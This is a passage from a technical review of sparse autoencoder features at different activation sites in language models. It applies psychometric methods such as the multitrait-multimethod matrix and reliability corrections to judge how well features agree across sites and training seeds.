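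Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found erasure in a different part of the model. They measured the cosine between each sublayer's output and the stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. A negative cosine suggests that the sublayer is erasing something. The cosines were mostly positive in the early layers, then largely negative until the middle of the model, where they turned positive. The two results are hard to compare because Gerstner and Schütze counted every neuron equally, however rarely it is active, while Csordás and colleagues looked at whole outputs on a few prompts. Csordás and colleagues also point out that their cosine misses anything new that a sublayer writes while it erases something else. For now it seems safest to expect erasing features at any depth.

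*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes attention heads and MLP layers in GELU-4L, a four-layer model, that remove directions written by earlier layers. Direct logit attribution gave misleading results there because it estimates a component's effect on the prediction as if the component's output stayed in the residual stream until the end. The same mistake is possible with a feature at an MLP or attention output, because its decoder direction describes what the sublayer adds, which a later layer may remove.

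### The stream's history and size

The residual stream's norm grows as sublayers add their outputs to it. Csordás and colleagues measured the ratio of each sublayer's output norm to the norm of the stream it joins. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. A residual-stream dictionary trained in the second half of such a model therefore mostly has to represent the outputs of earlier layers.

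Suppose an MLP's output is perpendicular to the residual stream and a tenth as long. The output then accounts for about 1% of the stream's squared length. The layer 3 residual-stream dictionary for Pythia-70M is considered accurate, but it left 4% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary with that much error could miss everything such an MLP added. The information in an MLP feature may therefore still be in the stream even if the residual-stream dictionary has no matching feature.

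The same arithmetic may explain a result from the original 2024 Gemma Scope release. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with their dictionaries' reconstructions. At a given L0, the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly comparable across the three sites, but the model's prediction error consistently rose more with the residual-stream dictionaries. They conjecture that even a small error in the stream has a large effect, because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through it. An error that is large relative to one sublayer's output is still small relative to the stream. If two dictionaries both leave 10% of the variance unexplained, and the MLP's output is a tenth as long as the stream, then the residual-stream dictionary's error has 100 times the squared length of the MLP dictionary's error.

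This explanation fits what Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, where removing the residual stream's error terms did the most damage. McDougall and colleagues reported the same pattern for Gemma 3 in 2025, although the plot they refer to covers only residual-stream dictionaries. A direct test would be to add errors of the same absolute length at each site and see whether the difference in prediction error disappears.

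Delta loss, the increase in prediction error, is a poor way to decide which site has the better features. An MLP-output dictionary can have a low delta loss simply because that MLP has little effect on the model's predictions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* accounts for this by dividing the delta loss by the increase in error from setting the site's activations to zero, then subtracting the result from one. Its attention dictionaries for GPT-2 Small scored between 76% and 99%. But this measure probably favours the residual stream, because setting the whole stream to zero raises the error so much that even a crude reconstruction would score well.

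The small size of a sublayer's output also affects methods that don't use dictionaries. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) builds on Patchscopes, which copies an activation vector into a second run of the model and prompts the model to describe the vector's meaning. For the token "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model gave a sensible description of the stream before the MLP and described the stream after it as "British Princess", but it described the MLP's output on its own as the car company Tesla. Multiplying that output by a constant before copying it changed the description to "Royalty Title of a Woman", which is roughly what the MLP would have to add to the stream.

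For "Red Hot Chili Peppers", multiplying the MLP output of layer 5 by 3 gave "Chemical Compound", multiplying it by 9 gave "Rock band", and multiplying it by 12 gave "Band from California". This suggests that the unscaled output had the right direction but was too short for the model to interpret.

The evidence is rather weak, though. The method tests a range of multipliers and picks the one whose description scores best, which gives it more chances to succeed than Patchscopes, which always uses a multiplier of 1. Amplification also improved descriptions of the residual stream itself. At layer 4, the description for "Alexander the Great" changed from Barack Obama to an ancient Greek king. Jacobi and Niv have therefore shown that an MLP output can look meaningless when it isn't, but they haven't shown that low readability is specific to MLP outputs.

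Lieberum and colleagues avoided part of this problem by rescaling activations before training, which made short vectors no harder to reconstruct than long ones. But rescaling the whole stream does not increase the MLP's share of it. Activation values also still can't be compared between sites after training, because the released Gemma Scope dictionaries work on the original, unscaled activations. An activation of 5 may be large for an MLP feature and negligible for a feature in the stream.

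### What attention outputs contain

The sites also differ in the kind of information they carry. The features of attention outputs reflect attention's role of moving information between token positions. In 2024, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* described three families of features that turned up in every model studied:

- Induction features include one that is active on "black" in a text that has already mentioned a "blackboard", and that predicts "board". There were hundreds of them, each for a different next token.
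- Local context features respond to something nearby, such as the fact that the current sentence is a question.
- High-level context features respond to the topic of the whole text, such as pets.

GPT-2 Small also had features for continuing a sequence ("16" makes "17" more likely), detecting repeated tokens, and predicting names that had already appeared.

The researchers tested their label for the "board" feature more thoroughly than most labels are tested. They wrote a simple rule that finds places where "board" should come next by induction, and compared it with the feature's activations. When the feature was highly active, the rule almost always applied. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive at 68 places where the rule applied. The researchers checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was clearly not the right prediction there, often because another token was a better one.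 This is good evidence for what the feature measures at its own site. It doesn't show that the residual stream or the MLP output lacks a similar feature, and the residual stream should be able to have one, since the attention output is part of it.

The list of families came from inspecting features by hand, and its compilers did not expect it to be complete. Lieberum and colleagues found less subjective evidence of the same difference by measuring how reconstruction error changes with position in the text, using the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error for attention rises over roughly the first 100 tokens and then stays flat, while the error for the MLP output peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly. They speculate that attention has more to represent when the context is long, while MLPs mostly process short phrases. This would also explain why Minegishi and colleagues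 found that attention-output dictionaries separated word senses best, since the surrounding text usually determines a word's sense.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* used the heads' joined outputs, before the final linear map W_O, and assumed that a dictionary trained after W_O would have the same features. The features can differ, even though a linear map turns a sum of directions into the sum of the mapped directions. A dictionary with a limited number of features mainly represents the directions that vary most, and W_O changes which directions those are. If W_O shrinks a direction to a tenth of its length, the variance along it falls to a hundredth, and representing that direction in a dictionary trained after W_O reduces its reconstruction error very little.

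A later study shows that W_O does in fact suppress many directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions the activations at each site effectively use. They took millions of activation vectors and computed the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the resulting matrix, which describe how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With p_k = σ_k / Σσ, the effective rank is

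exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6, or 64% of the available dimensions, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues also removed the directions with the least variation and ran the model on the rest. For attention outputs, keeping 39% of the directions was enough to avoid more than 99% of the damage from removing the output entirely. Reaching the same threshold took 95% of the directions for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream.

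They describe the low rank of attention outputs as universal, but their appendix contains cases where the residual stream has a lower effective rank. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for the attention output and 990 for the stream. In Qwen3-8B, the order was also reversed on program code, with 2,410 for the attention output and 2,000 for the stream, but not on Chinese text. MLP outputs still had the highest rank in all of these cases. A few directions with very large singular values could explain the stream's lower rank, since effective rank falls when a few singular values dominate. Anyone comparing sites in a Qwen model should therefore measure the rank at each site.

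Lower rank makes directions overlap slightly more. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, so going from the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B to an effective 2,500 raises the typical cosine from about 0.016 to 0.020.

The effect on training is much larger. Ordinary dictionaries start from random directions, many of which point mostly along dimensions where attention outputs hardly vary. Wang and colleagues found that a large share of the features trained on attention outputs were dead, meaning they were never active in ten million tokens. The following figures are for Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries with 32,768 features and an L0 of 64.

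| Layer | Dead features, attention output | Dead features, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75.7% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| 23 | 56.7% | 0.1% |

At layer 7, the attention and residual-stream dictionaries have the same nominal width, but the attention dictionary has only about 8,000 working features, while the residual-stream dictionary has over 32,700. The attention dictionary should therefore behave like a much narrower one, with broader features and more merging, and researchers could easily mistake this for a property of attention.

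The training method is at least partly responsible for the dead features. When Wang and colleagues initialised the features within the directions along which attention outputs vary most, the number of dead features at layer 15 fell from about 16,100 to 4, at an L0 of 50. An older remedy, an extra loss term that revives inactive features, left about 55. Since the older remedy works without changing the starting directions, the low rank of attention outputs can't be the whole explanation, and Wang and colleagues say the underlying cause is unresolved. With the new starting directions, the extra working features reduced the normalised reconstruction error only from 0.334 to 0.317. Still, a comparison of sites should match the number of working features as well as the nominal width.

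## The multitrait-multimethod matrix for sites and dictionaries

Two "French" features from different sites can disagree because one dictionary has merged French with another concept, or because most of its features are dead. They can also agree for reasons other than both representing French, so a single correlation between them is hard to interpret. Psychologists had the same problem with ratings of people. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike cited ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated .63 with voice quality. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a "halo effect", in which a rater's general opinion of a person influences every rating.

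### Four kinds of correlation and four conditions

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods each and correlating every measure with every other. They called a test a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend both on the trait and on the way of measuring it. The resulting matrix has four kinds of cell:

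| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Reliability | Convergent validity |
| Different traits | Heterotrait-monomethod | Heterotrait-heteromethod |

Suppose researchers measure anxiety and ambition, each with a questionnaire and with friends' ratings. If people take the anxiety questionnaire twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores is the questionnaire's reliability. Its correlation with friends' ratings of anxiety is a convergent validity. Its correlation with the ambition questionnaire is a heterotrait-monomethod value, and its correlation with friends' ratings of ambition is a heterotrait-heteromethod value.

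A1 denotes trait A measured by method 1, and r(A1, A2) is the correlation between A1 and A2. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions, which should hold for all traits and all pairs of methods.

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly better than chance, and well enough to justify further study: r(A1, A2) > 0.
2. They should agree better than measures with neither trait nor method in common: r(A1, A2) > r(A1, B2) and r(A1, A2) > r(B1, A2).
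3. They should agree better than measures of different traits by the same method: r(A1, A2) > r(A1, B1) and r(A1, A2) > r(A2, B2).
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method: if r(A1, B1) > r(A1, C1), then r(A2, B2) > r(A2, C2) and r(A1, B2) > r(A1, C2).

Only the first condition concerns convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity.

Campbell and Fiske found that published data often failed to meet these conditions. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, courtesy correlated .74 with honesty when classmates rated both, but courtesy as rated by classmates correlated only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. In most of the matrices they collected, the method influenced the scores more than the trait did.

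Campbell and Fiske estimated a method's influence by comparing the correlation between two traits measured by the same method with their correlation when each was measured by a different method. In an artificial example, these correlations were .51 and .22. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference of .29 reflects method variance.

### Three concepts at two sites

For dictionaries, concepts replace traits and texts replace people. Each method is a combination of site and dictionary type, such as an SAE on the MLP output. Each entry in the matrix is the correlation between two features' activity over the same held-out texts.

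The numbers in the following matrix are invented. The reliabilities, in parentheses, describe how closely a feature's activity repeats when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed.

| | French, MLP | Law, MLP | Female, MLP | French, stream | Law, stream | Female, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, MLP | (.90) | | | | | |
| Law, MLP | .35 | (.90) | | | | |
| Female, MLP | .35 | .35 | (.90) | | | |
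| French, stream | .60 | .15 | .15 | (.80) | | |
| Law, stream | .15 | .60 | .15 | .35 | (.80) | |
| Female, stream | .15 | .15 | .60 | .35 | .35 | (.80) |

The two French features correlate .60, which is well above zero. This is also higher than the .15 between French at one site and law at the other, and the .35 between French and law at the same site, so the first three conditions hold. The condition about patterns can't be tested here because all the correlations between different concepts at a site are equal, which leaves no order to preserve.

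Real correlations would vary. Suppose the French–law, French–female and law–female correlations were .50, .30 and .25 at the MLP output and .45, .35 and .20 in the stream. The order is the same at both sites. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this similarity, the correlation between the two lists. Here it is .90, but that is a weak estimate because it rests on only three pairs. Ten concepts would give 45.

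The gap between .35 and .15 gives a method variance of about .20, though the reliabilities are not quite equal. One plausible source is the length of the activation vector. On texts where the MLP writes a long vector, many of its features may be strongly active together. Sparsity can have the opposite effect because it limits how many features can be active at once, so the gap might be negative with real dictionaries.

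If every .60 were .30 instead, the French features would still agree better than chance, and .30 would still be twice .15. But .30 is below .35, so the third condition would fail. The French feature at the MLP output would behave more like the law feature at the same site than like the French feature in the stream. Someone who had studied the French feature at one site would have little reason to expect the findings to carry over to the other.

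Campbell and Fiske thought that this failure was typical of research on individual differences, so it wouldn't make the features worthless. They suggested three explanations for why two methods might not converge at all: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. In the last case, they thought the failure might lead to better concepts. They also disagreed with Bridgman's view that two procedures always define two concepts, and required only partial agreement between the procedures.

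Mechanistic Validity adapts the matrix to circuits, with circuits as the traits and procedures for finding them as the methods. Its version also requires different circuits to correlate more strongly when found by the same method than when found by different methods. Campbell and Fiske did not require this, and it seems to be a mistake. If the method had no effect on the results, the two correlations would be equal, so an ideal instrument would fail the test.

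### Seeds are interchangeable, sites are not

Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, distinguish between interchangeable and structurally different methods. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, give an example of each. Students picked at random to rate a professor are interchangeable, because other randomly picked students would do as well. A person's own report of depression, a parent's report and a sibling's report are structurally different, because each may contain information that the others lack and a randomly picked person could not replace the parent.

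Two training seeds are interchangeable in this sense. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that independent runs with the same data and architecture should produce equivalent sets of features. If they don't, the discrepancy is due to the measure.

Because the two sites differ structurally, low agreement between their features could mean that one measures French badly, or that both are good measures of different things, such as whether French is readable from the stream and whether this particular MLP writes it. In the altered matrix, the features repeat well across seeds, so random variation in training can't explain a correlation as low as .30. The next step would be to look at the texts on which the features disagree. If the MLP feature is inactive mainly where earlier layers had already supplied the information, the features probably measure different things. If there is no such pattern,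 a bad measure is more likely.

Researchers can also test statistically whether methods are interchangeable. Interchangeable methods should have the same baseline score and the same increase in score for a given increase in the trait, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* treats this property as a precondition for regarding methods as interchangeable. Dictionaries at two sites would usually fail the test simply because their activations are on different scales, so researchers would have to standardise the activations before they could interpret a failure.

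### Agreement that comes from the method

Campbell and Fiske placed reliability, the agreement between very similar methods, on a continuum with validity, the agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two SAEs trained at different sites in the same layer is closer to reliability than the difference in sites suggests.

One reason is that the stream leaving a layer already contains the MLP's output. Campbell and Fiske reported a comparable case in ratings of trainee clinical psychologists. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated .71, whereas teammate and self-ratings correlated .46. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, which was one of several possible reasons for the higher correlation.

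Campbell and Fiske usually dealt with overlap between methods by comparing correlations with one another instead of with zero. Overlap raises all the correlations between two methods, so the gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations remains informative. This works less well for a transformer. If an MLP writes a French component that is also sensitive to accents, the residual stream inherits that sensitivity, which raises the correlation between the French features at the two sites but not the correlation between French and law. It would be safer to compare the MLP output with the residual stream just before that output is added.

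Features from different sites can agree without being valid, partly because all SAEs have nearly the same objective. If most French in the training corpus is parliamentary, dictionaries at both sites may learn a single feature for French and parliamentary text. The two features would agree very well but measure French badly. Transcoders have a different input, but their training rewards merging in the same way.

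Experiments on artificial data show that different types of SAE can share this bias. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. They tested four types of SAE, each of which explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. All four found almost exclusively the most common directions. Researchers who compared only the three types other than TopK could therefore see good agreement on common concepts without learning that all three had missed most of the rest.

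Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, or with the decoder directions allowed to move only slightly. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding features for given concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Two dictionaries can therefore both score well without having learned much about the model's own directions.

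The baselines' remaining parts were still trained, so the result doesn't mean that SAEs are no better than random. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the results of clinical trials, compared its SAE with a completely untrained dictionary of the same size. The SAE's features matched experts' annotations, and received names that passed verification, far more often than the random features.

Other kinds of method would give more independent evidence:

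- A supervised probe learns from texts that people have labelled as French or not French. It has no sparsity penalty and does not reconstruct anything, but it will use anything that separates the labelled texts, including their topic.
- Single neurons need no training at all, but in *SAE-Audit* they did much worse than SAE features. If a neuron and an SAE feature disagree, the neuron is the likelier culprit.
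- The model's weights determine what later layers do with a direction, and examining them requires no texts. The weight-based scores in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* start from an SAE's decoder directions, though, so they inherit its errors. Starting from a probe's direction would avoid this.

A strong matrix would include at least one of these methods alongside the dictionaries. If French features at two sites agreed with each other but not with a good probe at either site, the dictionaries' shared training objective would be a likely explanation for the agreement.

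### Choosing dictionaries, features and texts

Dictionaries at different sites should have the same width, L0 and training data, but these settings can easily differ. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 features for the transformer and one of 12,288 for the state space model, because no suitable dictionary existed for the state space model and the researchers had to train one.

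Width alone can lower a correlation considerably. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one French feature, active on 10% of texts, and a wide one splits it into two features, each active on half of those texts. If features are scored only as active or inactive, the correlation between the original feature and either of the two is about .69, even though both dictionaries pick out exactly the same texts as French. Korznikov and colleagues avoided such differences by using the same initialisation, data order and settings for the SAEs they compared. When comparing sites, the number of working features should match too, and the comparison is worth repeating at several L0 values in case merging differs between the sites.

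Researchers also have to decide which feature at each site is "the French feature", because a dictionary has thousands of features and, unlike a psychologist's questionnaires, they come without names. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares dictionaries from different language models, pairs each feature with the one in the other dictionary whose activity correlates best with it. This is reasonable for measuring how much two dictionaries overlap, but it would be circular in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because choosing the stream feature that best matches the MLP feature inflates the value for convergent validity. Researchers should use labelled texts to choose the French feature at each site without looking at the other site, and then compute the matrix on new texts.

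The new texts matter because the best of many candidates can correlate highly by chance. For unrelated features, correlations over N texts typically scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The largest of 16,384 such correlations will be around four standard deviations above zero. That is about .40 with 100 texts, higher than the .30 in the altered matrix, and about .04 with 10,000 texts.

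Sparse features make the problem worse. Two features that are active on only one text, the same one, have a correlation of 1. If 16,384 features were each active on one random text out of 1,000, about 16 of them would match any given feature perfectly by chance. Researchers should therefore also require each feature to be active on a minimum number of texts.

A good chance baseline is to shuffle the texts at one site, so that its activations no longer correspond to those at the other site, and then repeat the entire search. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used a simpler baseline with image models, giving each feature another feature's match without searching again. This measures how well arbitrary pairs do, but not how well the best of thousands would do by chance. The study partly made up for this by scoring its matches on fresh images. It then repeated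 the scoring on a second sample of features with every rule fixed in advance.

The concepts have to be similar enough that they are hard to tell apart. If two features are each active on 1% of texts and never on the same ones, their correlation is about −.01. Almost any agreement between sites exceeds that, so a matrix of French, chemistry and baseball would meet the conditions on discriminant validity without showing much. A better matrix would use French, Spanish and formal writing, with texts that include plenty of informal French and formal Spanish. Campbell and Fiske similarly remarked that a measure of social poise should be distinguishable from leadership, and not just from aesthetic interests.

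Even a well-designed matrix measures only when features are active, not whether they have causal effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that up to 77% of the features that counted as recovered by correlation in a poor SAE had no causal effect, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

### Factor models

Psychologists today often analyse such matrices with factor models, which estimate how much of each score is due to the trait and how much to the method. A simple model for the invented numbers assumes that each feature's activity is the sum of a concept part, a site part and a remainder, that these parts are equally large for all features, and that the two sites' parts are unrelated. The two French features then share only their concept part, so their correlation of .60 means that the concept accounts for 60% of the variance. French and law correlate .15 across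 sites because the concepts are related. Within a site, where they correlate .35, they also share the site part, which accounts for the other .20.

The remaining 20% of the variance differs in source between the two sites. In the residual stream, where the reliability is .80, it is all random variation between seeds. At the MLP output, half is random and half is reliable but specific to one concept at that site.

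If the agreement between sites falls to .30, the concept accounts for 30% of the variance and the site still accounts for 20%. The reliable variance that neither explains grows to 30% in the stream and 40% at the MLP output. Under these assumptions, the lower agreement comes from stable differences in what the features respond to, not from noise.

The general form is the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, which *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* writes as

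y = τ + Λ_T T + Λ_M M + e

Here y contains the scores, T the traits, M the methods, e the remainders and τ the intercepts. The loadings in the matrices Λ_T and Λ_M describe how strongly each score depends on each trait and method. Unlike in the simple version, every loading can differ and the methods can correlate.

Three concepts at two sites provide too few correlations to estimate a factor model in which each feature loads on its concept and its site. The model has 16 unknowns: six loadings on concepts, six on sites, three correlations between concepts and one between sites. The matrix provides only 15 correlations between different features. Three sites would provide 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

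According to Marsh and colleagues, even with enough correlations, the model often fails to converge or produces impossible results such as negative variances, including on simulated data built to fit it. Experts have proposed several restricted versions but don't agree on which is best.

Another common problem is that one method's factor is indistinguishable from zero, which changes the meaning of the trait factor. Geiser and colleagues describe a study of quality of life in which the factor specific to mental health vanished, so the supposedly general factor effectively became a mental health factor. In their simulations, this problem was more common when every method had its own factor even though the methods were structurally different. The usual fit measures often failed to show that the model was wrong.

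For structurally different methods, Eid and colleagues recommend choosing one method as a reference and describing how the others differ from it. The residual stream is a natural reference, since later layers read from it. If the French features in the residual stream and the MLP output correlated at .60, the stream feature would account for 36% of the variance in the MLP feature, before any correction for unreliability. The rest would be error or specific to the MLP output. The choice of reference affects what the result means, so researchers should make it before seeing the data.

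Marsh and colleagues propose a less fragile approach. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimate the correlations between the combinations with measurement error removed, and then test Campbell and Fiske's conditions on those correlations. Their example crosses five constructs, such as interest and self-concept, with five school subjects, using data from 18,047 students. They treat differences between subjects as meaningful, not as error, because a student's interest in physics can differ from the same student's interest in biology. This treatment also suits activation sites. For features, the indicators could come from dictionaries trained with different seeds at the same site.

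### Matrices in research on language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applies the matrix to what language models write. The traits are the model's position on an issue, the range of views it expresses and its stability. The methods are ways of asking, such as asking directly, paraphrasing the question, translating it or assigning the model a persona. The paper places nine existing metrics in this scheme, including one that measures how much a model's answers vary when the question is paraphrased.

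The cells of the proposed matrix contain metrics instead of correlations, so none of Campbell and Fiske's conditions can be checked. Each cell in the stability row also measures how much a way of asking changes the answer, so the trait in that row is itself a method effect. The proposal is useful as a list of things to vary when testing a model, but it doesn't yet separate trait variance from method variance.

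*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a matrix of correlations for two tools that score the psychological content of online posts on 26 scales. The two tools' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only .06. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration and notes that correlations between different traits were similarly low, but by Campbell and Fiske's standards, such a low same-trait correlation is a clear failure of convergent validity.

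The paper also reports that within individual posts, the two tools' scores on the 26 scales had an average correlation of .71. That can happen if both tools give some scales high scores on nearly every post, even if they rank the posts differently on each scale. Likewise, a few features may be strongly active on almost any text, so correlating many features within one text could suggest good agreement between sites where there is little. Each pair of features therefore needs to be correlated across texts.

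The nearest thing to a multitrait-multimethod matrix for SAE features is a table in Mechanistic Validity's case study. It lists two SAE seeds, probing and weight analysis as methods, but includes a result only for the comparison between seeds, a verbal rating of "low-moderate" overlap. Even a complete version of the table could not reveal method variance, because it has no separate rows for different concepts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a matrix for features at different activation sites, although researchers could build one from the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

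## How well two dictionaries at the same site agree

Agreement between sites is hard to interpret without knowing how well two training runs at one site agree. In the invented matrix, the French features from the MLP output and the residual stream correlate .60. Retraining the residual-stream dictionary with a new random seed also changes its French feature, and the old and new versions correlate only .80. If those two versions also correlated .60, changing sites would make no more difference than retraining.

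### Correcting for unreliability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to allow for unreliable measures when correlating them. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that repeats across runs and a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the repeatable parts and to each other. The errors then increase the variance of both scores but not their covariance, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The correction for attenuation reverses this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

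.60 / √(.90 × .80) = .71

If retraining always produced the same features, the two French features would correlate about .71. In the altered matrix, correcting for imperfect repeatability raises their correlation only from .30 to .35. Because nobody has perfectly repeatable features, anyone who applies a finding about the actual MLP feature to the actual stream feature still has to rely on the uncorrected correlation of .60.

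The correction can also mislead because it assumes that the errors at the two sites are unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope release. In Gemma 2 2B, the MLP output and the residual stream have the same number of dimensions, so two dictionaries of equal width may have started from identical directions. If the trained features keep traces of those directions, part of the agreement between sites comes from the shared initialization, and the correction magnifies it.

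Correcting for low reliabilities can produce an impossible correlation. With reliabilities of .40 and .45, an observed correlation of .50 becomes 1.18. If researchers drop every feature that has no counterpart in the second run, they can also overestimate reliability, and the correction is then too small.

Finally, the correction can't remove a mistake that every run repeats, such as merging French with parliamentary text, because reliability across seeds counts it as part of the true score.

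### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosines were at least 0.7.

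By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. Among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. The threshold of 0.7 practically rules out chance matches, since two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so some of the shared features may be rather poor copies of each other.

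Later studies report very different figures, partly because they measure different things. *Position* averages the cosines of matched decoder directions instead of counting those above a threshold. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries and estimated how often each feature reappears. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compares the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its match.

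| Source | Model and site | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP output | Same partner in both pairings, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of features |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | The same | 30% of features |
| *Position* | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | Mean cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in at least 95% of other runs | 52% of features |
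| *Carrying Feature Ablations* | Image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, layer outputs | Removing either feature changes the output in nearly the same way | 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three settings |

The two Pythia-160M rows don't establish that the residual stream gives more reliable features than the MLP output, because the *Position* dictionaries were half as wide and the paper's 0.80 comes from the settings that gave the highest agreement among those tried. Paulo and Belrose compared the sites more directly, using 36 features per dimension at each. MLP features overlapped more between seeds than residual-stream features did in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia. None of these studies appears to give a figure for attention outputs or transcoders.

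The type of dictionary probably matters more. For the GPT-2 site in the table, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an L1-trained dictionary with about 62 active features per token, compared with 62% in a JumpReLU dictionary with 58 and 52% in a TopK dictionary with 64. The L1 dictionary explained less of the variance, though (83%, against 88% for JumpReLU and 89% for TopK). Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 training in GPT-2. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK may make training more likely to end in different solutions.

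*Position* found the opposite in Pythia-160M, where TopK dictionaries were among the most consistent. Its L1-trained dictionaries had many rarely active features that matched badly, which lowered their average, but it's unclear whether this explains the whole conflict. Until someone resolves it, anyone comparing a TopK dictionary at one site with a JumpReLU dictionary at another could mistake a difference in reliability for a difference between sites.

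*Position* and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also ignore the sign of the cosine, so exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. This probably matters little when comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds, but across sites it would match a feature that writes "Paris" with one that erases it.

Agreement also depends heavily on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, all at the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary trained with a variant of TopK on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 29% of the features matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule. With 5 million tokens, only 2% matched.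 These figures may overstate the agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

An average over a whole dictionary also doesn't show how reliable any one feature is. In *Position*, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, while the most frequent ones had 0.96. A feature for French should therefore have a closer match than one for a rare surname. But frequency can't replace checking for a match, since Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that were active more often than features present in all nine dictionaries.

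### Directions, subspaces and effects

Gerasimov and colleagues found that 10% of the features in their main GPT-2 experiment reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. Such a feature might be an accident of training, but the runs might also describe the same part of the activations with different directions. Suppose one run learns four features whose directions are the axes of a four-dimensional space:

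(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another run learns

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Each feature in one set has a cosine similarity of ½ or −½ with every feature in the other, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

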